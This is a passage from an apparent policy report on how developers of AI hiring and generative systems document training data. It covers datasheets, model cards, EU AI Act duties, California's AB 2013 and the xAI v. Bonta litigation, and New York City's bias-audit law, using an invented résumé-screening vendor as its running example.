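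Liu and Sharma's method records each training step by storing short fingerprints of the data used and of the model before and after the step. It also repeats a random selection of steps to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. An auditor can then ask whether a particular document was in the training data. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a reference run at the top of that range, it slowed training by at most 19%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar approach for post-training, which repeats selected parts of the work afterwards in enclaves on ordinary processors.

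Random repetition catches large frauds more easily than small ones. If the developer cheated in 300 steps, an auditor who repeats 1% of all the steps has a 95% chance of catching at least one false step. If it cheated in only one, she has a 1% chance. Liu and Sharma reply that a false step must either change much of the model, which makes it easier to detect, or show up in the fingerprints. Their practical version also depends on software that runs on the developer's own machines, and they assume the developer can't tamper with it.

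A vendor could use this method to back up a promise that it had left a client's applications out of its training data. The method would be much less useful for uncovering a client's instruction to avoid applicants over fifty, because every fingerprint could match whatever the recruiters' reasons for their decisions were.

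## Dataset and model documentation

Researchers have designed standard forms for describing datasets and models. A good description might tell an investigator what she needs to know without giving her the data. For example, a vendor that knows a client told its recruiters to avoid applicants over fifty can write that on the form. Whether a description is this informative depends on the questions on the form and on how candidly the developer answers them.

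### The main formats

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) proposed the same for training data. The form has more than fifty questions, and a few bear directly on discrimination: what label each record carries, whether the records are a representative sample and how the creator checked, which groups of people the dataset identifies and in what proportions, and whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions before they collect any data. They don't want software to fill in the form, because answering it is supposed to make people think about what they are doing.

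Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a format for documenting collections of text and speech. The current version is McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024). Under this version, dataset creators should report the age, gender, race, social class and first language of the people whose words are in the dataset, and separately of the annotators who label it. In the hiring example, the recruiters were in effect the annotators. Creators should also summarise related documents such as annotation guides, and the client's instruction about applicants over fifty would belong in that summary.

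The guide requires creators to give specific categories or ranges instead of writing "all races" or "all ages", and to say when they don't know something. These two rules would prevent a lot of evasion. If people haven't reported their own gender, the guide recommends using surveys of similar populations instead of guessing from names.

A model card describes the finished model in a page or two. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, want developers to publish test results for each group and for combinations of groups. They cite a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against black women because it hired women as secretaries and black people in its factories, even though the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

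Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to say much about proprietary training data, but they ask for at least the proportion of each group in it. One of their sample model cards covers a program that rates how toxic online comments are. The card describes the training data in a few lines, yet its test results show that an early version of the program did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version did much better. The test comments were artificial and covered only a narrow range of sentences.

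They would also like readers of a digital card to be able to change the decision threshold and see the results. The supermarket chain could then have seen how its 50% cut-off would affect women before it bought the screener.

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, drew on all these proposals for its *ABOUT ML Reference Document*. The guidance treats documentation as a process that begins when a team plans a system and continues after release. It recommends that teams consult the communities the system will affect and record what they did with the feedback. Colleagues can later hold a team to its recorded answers, even if the company never publishes them.

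### One dataset, described twice

Suppose the invented vendor fills in a datasheet for its 50,000 job applications. It could answer four of the questions in either of these ways.

| Question | Candid answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the label? | "Whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. We don't know how anyone performed at work. One of the twelve clients had told its recruiters to avoid applicants over fifty." | "A suitability rating based on the judgement of experienced hiring professionals." |
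| Is the sample representative? | "No. We took what our clients had kept. Only 100 applicants were over fifty, whereas about one in ten applicants to our clients is." | "The data covers a wide range of industries, regions and career stages." |
| Which groups does it identify? | "We estimated age from graduation dates. We have no data on sex, ethnicity or disability, so we haven't compared those groups." | "The dataset contains no protected characteristics." |
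| Could anything in it lead to unfair treatment? | "Recruiters interviewed 35% of applicants with a career gap and 60% of the others. Surveys suggest that career gaps are about three times as common among women." | "Users should follow applicable law and best practice." |

A reader of the candid answers can see that the label measures recruiters' opinions, that one client's policy has biased it against older people, and that the dataset has only 100 applicants over fifty, when a representative one would have about 5,000. She also knows to test whether the model penalizes career gaps. These are most of the facts an investigator would look for first in the records themselves.

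The vague answers would hide all this, although each could be defended as true, since recruiters are hiring professionals and the dataset has no column for sex or ethnicity. A hurried buyer may even find the lack of such a column reassuring.

The investigator can't use even the candid answers to train a fairer model, or to find out whether recruiters interviewed older applicants with career gaps less often than younger ones with gaps. A description can replace the data only for questions its writer thought to answer. But some of those questions are decisive, as the question about the label would have been in Obermeyer and colleagues' health-care study.

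### How developers fill in the forms

Datasheets and model cards are popular with researchers, but developers have been less thorough in filling them in. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each proposal has been cited more than 2,000 times, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet before adding a training dataset to their registries.

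The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), covers 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. Developers completed the training section most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. The gaps in the evaluation section matter for discrimination because results for different groups belong there.

Yang, Liang and Zou found a similar pattern in 7,433 dataset descriptions on the same site, in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section of their description filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Creators wrote least in the section on considerations for using the data, where they should discuss bias.

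These figures are more than two years old and come from a site where people share models and datasets openly. Companies that sell hiring software may do better or worse. Completion rates also overstate the quality of documentation, since the vendor's vague answers would count as a completed form.

The wording and order of the questions can affect the answers. When Gebru and colleagues tested their form with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the form. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked factual questions instead. This change probably helps investigators too, because an account of what the developer did is more useful to them than a claim that it complied with the law.

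*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) also found a substantial gap between public model cards and the original proposal. It introduced a tool that reminds data scientists to complete missing sections, especially those on ethics, and reported benefits in a laboratory study.

Outsiders can sometimes write the documentation themselves. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides full datasheets for three datasets common in fairness research: Adult (census records), German Credit (loans) and COMPAS (criminal risk scores). It concludes that doing this for many more would be impractical and introduces a shorter format. Outsiders also need access to the data or to good records of it, which they rarely have for commercial systems.

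### Whether documentation changes what people do

The most direct evidence is Karen Boyd's experiment in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. Eleven also received a datasheet. Those engineers opened it and mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

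So a datasheet can help people notice problems. But the sample was small, and engineers who know a researcher is listening may pay more attention to ethics than they would at work. The datasheet helped only because it contained useful information. An engineer who received the vendor's vague answers might have looked less closely than one who received nothing.

The study of 32,111 model cards also included an experiment. Researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately. This gives developers a commercial reason to write documentation, though a card can attract users without making them more careful. Neither experiment tested whether documentation leads anyone to build a fairer model.

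### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. Under Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider (the developer that puts a system on the market) must properly manage its training, validation and test data. This covers where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what the provider assumes it measures. The provider must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

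The rule about assumptions could be the most useful of these in a discrimination case. The vendor would have to state that it treats an interview invitation as a measure of suitability, and an investigator could then ask why.

Article 10 also requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Davenport leads the European working group drafting standards on this article. The Act's preamble extends the requirement to labels. But the Act sets no minimum for any group, so a vendor could try to argue that 100 applicants over fifty are enough.

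Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation before putting them on the market. Annex IV lists the contents and uses the word "datasheets". The provider must describe the origin of the training data, how it selected and labelled the records, how accurate the system is for the groups it will be used on, and any potentially discriminatory impacts. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years, which should be long enough for most lawsuits.

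The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed these duties because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. They apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring, lending and similar uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to provide. Many vendors of hiring tools are small, so the questions on that form will matter a good deal.

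The Omnibus also confirms an exemption for existing systems. If a vendor sells its screener to one customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to others without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for hiring tools is meant for regulators rather than the public. The tools' makers assess their own compliance, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the documentation unless an authority asks for it. Customers get instructions for use, which should include the system's performance for particular groups where appropriate. Rejected applicants get neither document. The Act separately requires public summaries of training data for general-purpose models.

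### Checking a description without the data

Critics of documentation object that nobody can verify it without seeing the data. The people who designed datasheets and model cards largely agree. Gebru and colleagues say a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues say a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They also recommend third-party audits. Shen and colleagues point out that omissions are especially hard to detect. An outsider may be able to test whether a model learned from a particular document, but won't know what to test for if the developer left a source off the list.

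The German Credit dataset contains 1,000 loans made in the 1970s, and researchers have often used it to study sex discrimination. In *South German Credit Data* (2019), the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the standard list explaining its codes was wrong. One code that supposedly meant "female" also covered single men, so researchers can't tell the sex of many borrowers from the data. The error lasted for decades even though anyone could download the dataset. Grömping corrected it with the help of older German sources, which suggests that data access and good documentation are each of limited use without the other.

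Some false statements can still be caught without the data. If the vendor writes that the client's recruiters were indifferent to career gaps, but the model gives such gaps a weight of −1.2, the vendor would need to explain the discrepancy. People who helped make the dataset, such as one of those recruiters, could also report a false statement. Shen and colleagues expect that checks on how developers obtained their data may have to start with complaints from workers, consumers or data suppliers who know that a disclosure is wrong.

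Another objection is that developers write the documentation afterwards and make their decisions look more deliberate than they were. The vendor may have used interview invitations as its label because its clients had nothing else, and only later described them as expert judgements. The Partnership on AI warns that teams which document late may permanently lose some information. The AI Act doesn't prevent late documentation, since a provider can meet the Article 11 deadline by writing the file after training the model. A stricter rule could require a dated first version before training begins. The vendor could lodge a cryptographic commitment to that version with a regulator, so that it couldn't rewrite its reasons later without being detected.

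Supporters of documentation can reply that even an incomplete or false signed record is useful as evidence about the developer. If the developer recorded that only 100 applicants were over fifty, it can't later claim that it didn't know. If it wrote that the sample was representative and an inspector finds only 100 applicants over fifty, it has misled the authorities. If it wrote nothing, it has broken the law. In each case, a regulator can identify who was at fault and for what.

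This reply is strongest where the law requires developers to take care. It is weaker in a US disparate treatment case, because knowing about a harm is not the same as intending it. A legally required file should at least be harder to withhold as legal advice than Workday's bias tests were.

The trouble is that a record which can be used against the vendor gives it a reason to be vague. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets can create legal risks for the organisations that write them. The AI Act counters this with fines, but for smaller companies they are modest. Failing to meet the documentation requirements can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for smaller companies the lower figure is the limit. For a vendor with a turnover of €10 million, that is €300,000. If authorities inspect one vendor in 20 each year and always impose the maximum, vague answers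 cost the vendor an average of

0.05 × €300,000 = €15,000 a year

A candid datasheet answer that puts off one large customer could easily cost a vendor more than a fine for a misleading one. The vendor has more to fear from an order to take its product off the market. It will take that threat seriously only if it believes that inspectors might compare the datasheet with its records. Inspectors needn't do so often, but they need the power to see the data.

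## Laws that require public summaries of training data

California and the EU now require some developers to publish summaries of their training data. Anyone can read these summaries, unlike a hiring tool's technical file. Both laws target the makers of chatbots, image generators and similar models. The invented screener only produces a score, so neither law requires its vendor to publish a summary. If the vendor had built the screener on a language model, that model's developer would have to publish a summary, and the vendor might have to as well if it had modified the model substantially.

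### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training data on their websites before they make a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022 and substantial updates, including fine-tuning. Small companies are not exempt, but the law exempts systems used only for security and integrity or only for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

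The summary must cover twelve topics, some of which could help someone investigating discrimination.

| Topic | Possible use in a discrimination case |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Suggests whose writing or decisions the model learned from |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | May reveal a doubtful assumption |
| Number of data points | Little, without counts for each group |
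| Types of data points | May reveal what the labels record |
| Copyright, trademark and patent status | None |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Shows that another company may hold records |
| Whether it includes personal information | Shows that there may be records about people to ask for |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Little |
| Cleaning and processing, and the reasons for it | May reveal a filter that removed some groups' writing |
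| When the developer collected the data | May show that the data predates a change in hiring practice |
| When the developer first used it | Helps to establish what the developer had before release |
| Use of synthetic data | May point to another model whose biases this one copied |

The most promising item is the types of data points, which the statute defines, for labelled data, as the types of labels. A developer that tuned a model on recruiters' decisions should therefore have to disclose that. Obermeyer and colleagues needed similar information to explain the disparity in the health-care algorithm.

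However, the list doesn't include how many people of each sex, race or age the data covers, who labeled it, or how well the model works for different groups. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the statute doesn't require developers to report on bias or on what they did about it. The statute also doesn't define how detailed a "high-level" summary must be.

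### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The Act's preamble says the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed and help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights.

Unlike California, the EU gives developers a form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the six-page template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. In the first part, developers identify themselves, the model and the kinds of data, such as text or images. The second part covers data sources, including public datasets, private datasets, material the developer collected from websites, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. In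 the third, developers explain how they dealt with copyright holders who had opted out of data mining and how they removed illegal content.

For material from websites, large developers must list the domains that supplied the most content, up to the top 10% of domains they collected from. This list is probably the most useful part for someone studying bias, who could check whether it includes forums known for racist posts and how far English-language sites dominate it. The question about illegal content helps less, since most stereotypes are legal.

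The template has no required field for the make-up of the data by race, sex or age. SpeakLeash, the project behind the Polish model Bielik, used the optional comments field to describe the regions and languages its data covers, and mentioned Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Speakers of those two languages can at least tell that the developer considered them.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began.

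### What the leading developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements for California by January 2026. Sokhansanj found both general, OpenAI's particularly so. OpenAI's statement covers its systems together. According to Popular AI, it lists public material, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic generation as data sources, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. xAI's statement also lists only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

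Orr (2026) complains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such statements give no way to compare how different datasets might affect particular groups. An investigator might find, for example, that a hiring tool built on an OpenAI model disfavours older applicants. Bone and colleagues found that age bias can grow when a model learns from example answers, so she would want to know who wrote the answers and what they were told to prefer. She would learn from the statement only that human trainers supplied some of the data.

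Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, suggests that this vagueness is part of a wider trend. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which xAI scored 14. The index found that developers were least transparent about training data and computing power, and that they also differed most from one another in this area. Orr adds that developers are especially secretive about how they acquired their data and about its characteristics.

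### Grading five summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries that followed the EU template. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They then searched an index of open-source models and found summaries for four models from smaller developers. They also included a document accompanying Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary.

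The researchers graded each document on up to 242 items, skipping any that didn't apply. Whether the document gave the developer's name was one item, and whether it gave the developer's contact details was another. They scored each item 1 if the information was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, then multiplied the score by a weight for the item's importance. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency grade, and scores for accessibility and comprehension made up a usefulness grade. One researcher graded every document and another checked the results.

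| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Phi-4 document left out whole sections. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

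The order in the middle of the table may be wrong. Blankvoort and colleagues say that each document's overall score is the average of its section scores, but averaging the section scores they published gives SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness instead of 86%, and Bielik about 83% instead of 71%. Apertus still comes first and Phi-4 last.

More importantly, these grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much the form reveals about discrimination. Bria AI says it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires few details about such data. The company could therefore earn an A for usefulness without saying anything about who appears in its pictures.

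Still, the results undermine the excuse that a decent summary is too much work. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), published in March, the same three researchers argue that well-funded companies can surely do what small teams have done. They had yet to find any summaries from the leading developers and suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. In January, Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were trying to understand the requirements.

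The Commission's enforcement powers began in August. At the end of October, Orr still described early compliance with the Californian and European rules as "broad and vague" at best, but gave only one detailed example, OpenAI's statement for California.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day, it posted a short statement that it said revealed no trade secrets. It then asked a federal court to block enforcement against it while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the arguments and how Judge Jesus Bernal answered them when he refused on 4 March 2026.

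xAI argued first that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Sokhansanj thinks the law's reach back to 2022 could help xAI, because a company that assembled its data before the law existed had more reason to expect that it could keep the details secret. But Bernal found the claim too abstract. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and its complaint admitted that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

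xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. Bernal thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between products, and applied a more lenient test. Under that test, the state must directly advance a substantial interest and must not demand more than necessary. He didn't believe that information about training data was useless to every consumer, but he wasn't sure that California needed everything it asked for. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but to get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

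Finally, xAI called the law too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal noted that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

The dispute about speech also raised the question of whether AB 2013 is about bias at all. xAI argued that California wanted to expose datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", which would make the law look more like political interference than product information. Bernal replied that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which had campaigned for the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggests it was meant to regulate what models produce.

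On appeal, the law's supporters have been more willing to talk about bias. A brief by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) cites a legislative analysis for the claim that transparency about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases". The brief treats bias as a technical fault rather than a political opinion. For example, a diagnostic model trained only on images of patients above a certain age may miss dangerous symptoms in younger people. California likewise argues that the summaries help people identify possible sources of a system's biases.

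US courts are more tolerant of laws that compel companies to state uncontroversial facts. A legislature could make the summaries more useful by asking a developer how many of its labelled résumés came from people over fifty, rather than whether the résumés were biased. The number would be closer to an uncontroversial fact, and it would be more useful to an investigator.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so losing it would not prevent xAI from winning the case.

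The court's reasoning could nevertheless affect many other laws. Whitmer and Rashkovich warn in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that if xAI wins on free speech grounds, companies could use the same argument to attack every state law on AI transparency, and any that Congress might pass. They work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, so they are not neutral, but Sokhansanj also thinks that xAI's arguments would threaten a wide range of disclosure laws, including some unrelated to AI.

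### Three gaps

Even if AB 2013 survives, developers may be able to comply with it without revealing much about discrimination. Shen and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to three gaps in disclosure policy.

Legislators regulate the quality of training data partly to reduce discrimination, but the public summaries they require developers to publish don't give auditors the records they need to check how well the data represents people. A list of data sources can still give users a rough idea of whether to trust a model's predictions about people like them.

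A good summary could still mislead its readers. Shen and colleagues point out that no transparency rule currently covers the design of the training algorithm, so a summary might make a model look biased even though its developer has reweighted the data to correct the bias.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what authorities make companies do. Shen and colleagues use US food labels as a warning because advocates of AI transparency often cite them as a model. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994, 48% of the products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

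AB 2013 doesn't say who should enforce it. The attorney general can probably use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each missing topic as a violation, a developer that published nothing about one model would owe at most

12 × $2,500 = $30,000

The statute does not specify whether each Californian user counts as a separate violation. The total penalty would be far larger if a court decided that each one does, so the threat depends heavily on how courts count. The EU's fines can run into millions of euros.

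Developers also have a good reason to disclose little, since a candid list of sources could help copyright holders sue them. Shen and colleagues conclude that a company may rationally prefer breaking a disclosure law to exposing itself to more serious liability.

Victims of discrimination can do little to enforce AB 2013 themselves. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private party must show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure. A rejected applicant may well have lost money because a model lowered her score, but she would struggle to show that she lost any because of the missing disclosure. Even if she succeeded, she could win only restitution or an order requiring the developer to comply. She would do better to sue under discrimination law.

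The impact gap is the difference between disclosing information and actually changing what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues cite research by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who found that most people can't understand or use the information that disclosure laws give them.

Bernal accepted that summaries help consumers compare AI products, but the person who suffers discrimination is often not the customer. Job applicants don't choose the employer's screening tool and usually don't know which language model it runs on. An employer that cared enough to read the summary could use it to choose a better tool.

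### What a list of contents leaves out

Orr accepts that training data is often a cause of discrimination, but doubts that even a much longer summary would make developers accountable. A list of a dataset's contents doesn't show why the developer included them or what else the developer could have done.

Orr's main example is web crawlers, the software that companies use to collect web pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, English-language pages from institutions that many other sites link to. Two developers could list the same domains in their summaries even if one had tested several ways of collecting pages and chosen the one that covered minority communities best, while the other had kept the default settings. To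 tell which developer had been careful, an outsider would need to see the reasons for their choices.

Orr is right about the statements developers have published so far, but the text of AB 2013 requires more than Orr's argument suggests. Developers must explain how their data serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned it. A developer that did this seriously would have to give some of its reasons. California could ask for fuller explanations without changing the law, unless the Ninth Circuit's ruling prevents it.

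The developer chooses what to put in a public summary, so even a fully completed one may not be enough to judge whether the developer took proper care, and someone has to be able to ask follow-up questions.

### Summaries as a starting point

Defenders of AB 2013 mostly make a modest claim for it. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, calls transparency "often the first step toward accountability" and lists bias among the risks that depend on training data. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, summarised on its page of the same name (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that large companies control almost all the information about how their models work, and that disclosure laws can break this monopoly. The institute wants to inform people as citizens as well as consumers. This matters for job applicants, who can still complain to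 a regulator or a legislator about a product they never chose.

According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), CAIDP and a group of AI researchers told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. This claim is too strong for detecting discrimination, because Gao and colleagues needed no summaries for their paired tests of hiring decisions.

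Summaries are more useful for tracing the source of a bias, but only if they name something that outsiders can examine. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset behind an early image generator. The researchers could do so because they had access to the dataset, and no summary would have mentioned the images. But a summary that names a public dataset lets anyone identify which models may have inherited its faults. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 scored 96% for transparency about its public datasets, so a researcher who noticed a stereotype in the model's answers would know where to start searching, which she would not know from a description such as "public internet data".

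A summary could also help someone who wants to sue. An allegation about biased training data helped keep *Mobley v. Workday* from being dismissed. If a developer stated on its website that its model was trained on customers' past hiring decisions, a plaintiff could quote that statement in her complaint, and her lawyers would know which records to request.

AB 2013 might not have helped Mobley, although Whitmer and Rashkovich mention *Mobley* in their defence of the law. The law covers generative systems available to the public, but Workday sells its tools to employers, and a tool that only scores or ranks applicants may not count as generative. To help applicants like Mobley, California would have to require summaries for models that make or influence decisions about people, including models that aren't generative.

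## Third-party audits and confidential access for regulators

Unlike someone who reads a summary of training data, an independent examiner can ask the developer what a vague sentence means and inspect records that the developer would never publish. If this examination is enough to hold a developer to account, the public doesn't need to see the data.

Much of an auditor's power depends on who appoints her. If the hypothetical vendor hires her, it decides what she examines and can choose someone else next year. If she is appointed under a court-backed settlement, the vendor has to answer her questions or explain its refusal to a judge. A regulator doesn't need the vendor's consent. All three might examine the same 50,000 job applications, but the vendor can ignore the findings of an auditor it hired, while a judge or regulator can punish it.

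### What New York City's bias audit measures

New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, the employer hires an independent auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website and tells applicants about the tool.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculations. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and uses the share of each group above that median in place of the selection rate. The auditor needs only a list of applicants with their groups and results, not the training data, which would probably be unavailable anyway. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues,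 2024) points out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data.

An audit that compares how many people in each group score above the median can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

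An employer could publish a ratio as low as 0.43 without violating Local Law 144, which sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool. The law also places no duties on vendors, because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Publishing a poor result might embarrass a developer, but the law can't require the developer to explain it.

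### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted the notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers with the same software can have different duties, and when an audit is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses a tool the law doesn't cover, or uses no tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the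 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers may have posted nothing because their audit results were unfavorable. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. A lawyer might well advise this. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, but anyone bringing a discrimination suit could use a low published ratio as evidence. Auditors in that study also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths guideline, yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80.

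Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This sounds like a contradiction, but most of it could come from the way of counting. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, and the ratios varied independently, the chance that a report contained at least one low ratio would be

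1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%

A buyer who hears that nearly all published ratios are above the guideline could thus wrongly conclude that nearly all tools are.

### What the published audits left out

The published audits are hard to interpret even when they look favourable. The law lets employers pool their records, so a company can post an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, which sells interview software. If one of them used a much higher cut-off than the others, its applicants would not learn this from the audit.

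For 16% of the reports, auditors relied on test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor made up the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would give roughly equal scores across groups no matter how biased the tool was.

The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked it for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selected s of the n people known to belong to a group, and the group of another x applicants is unknown. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

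s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

If a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.90. But if another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, the true ratio could be very different. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. On this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.80. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same way as the others, the figure was 28%.

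These gaps are all in the outcome data. An auditor could close most of them with better records from the employer, but even the vendor's entire training set would not help. However good the records are, the audit also can't show why a ratio is low, so it serves only the first of the four tasks, detecting a disparity.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) was supposed to catch employers that broke the law, mainly by acting on complaints. In June 2025, DCWP told the city council that it had not received many complaints and would take an "education-first approach".

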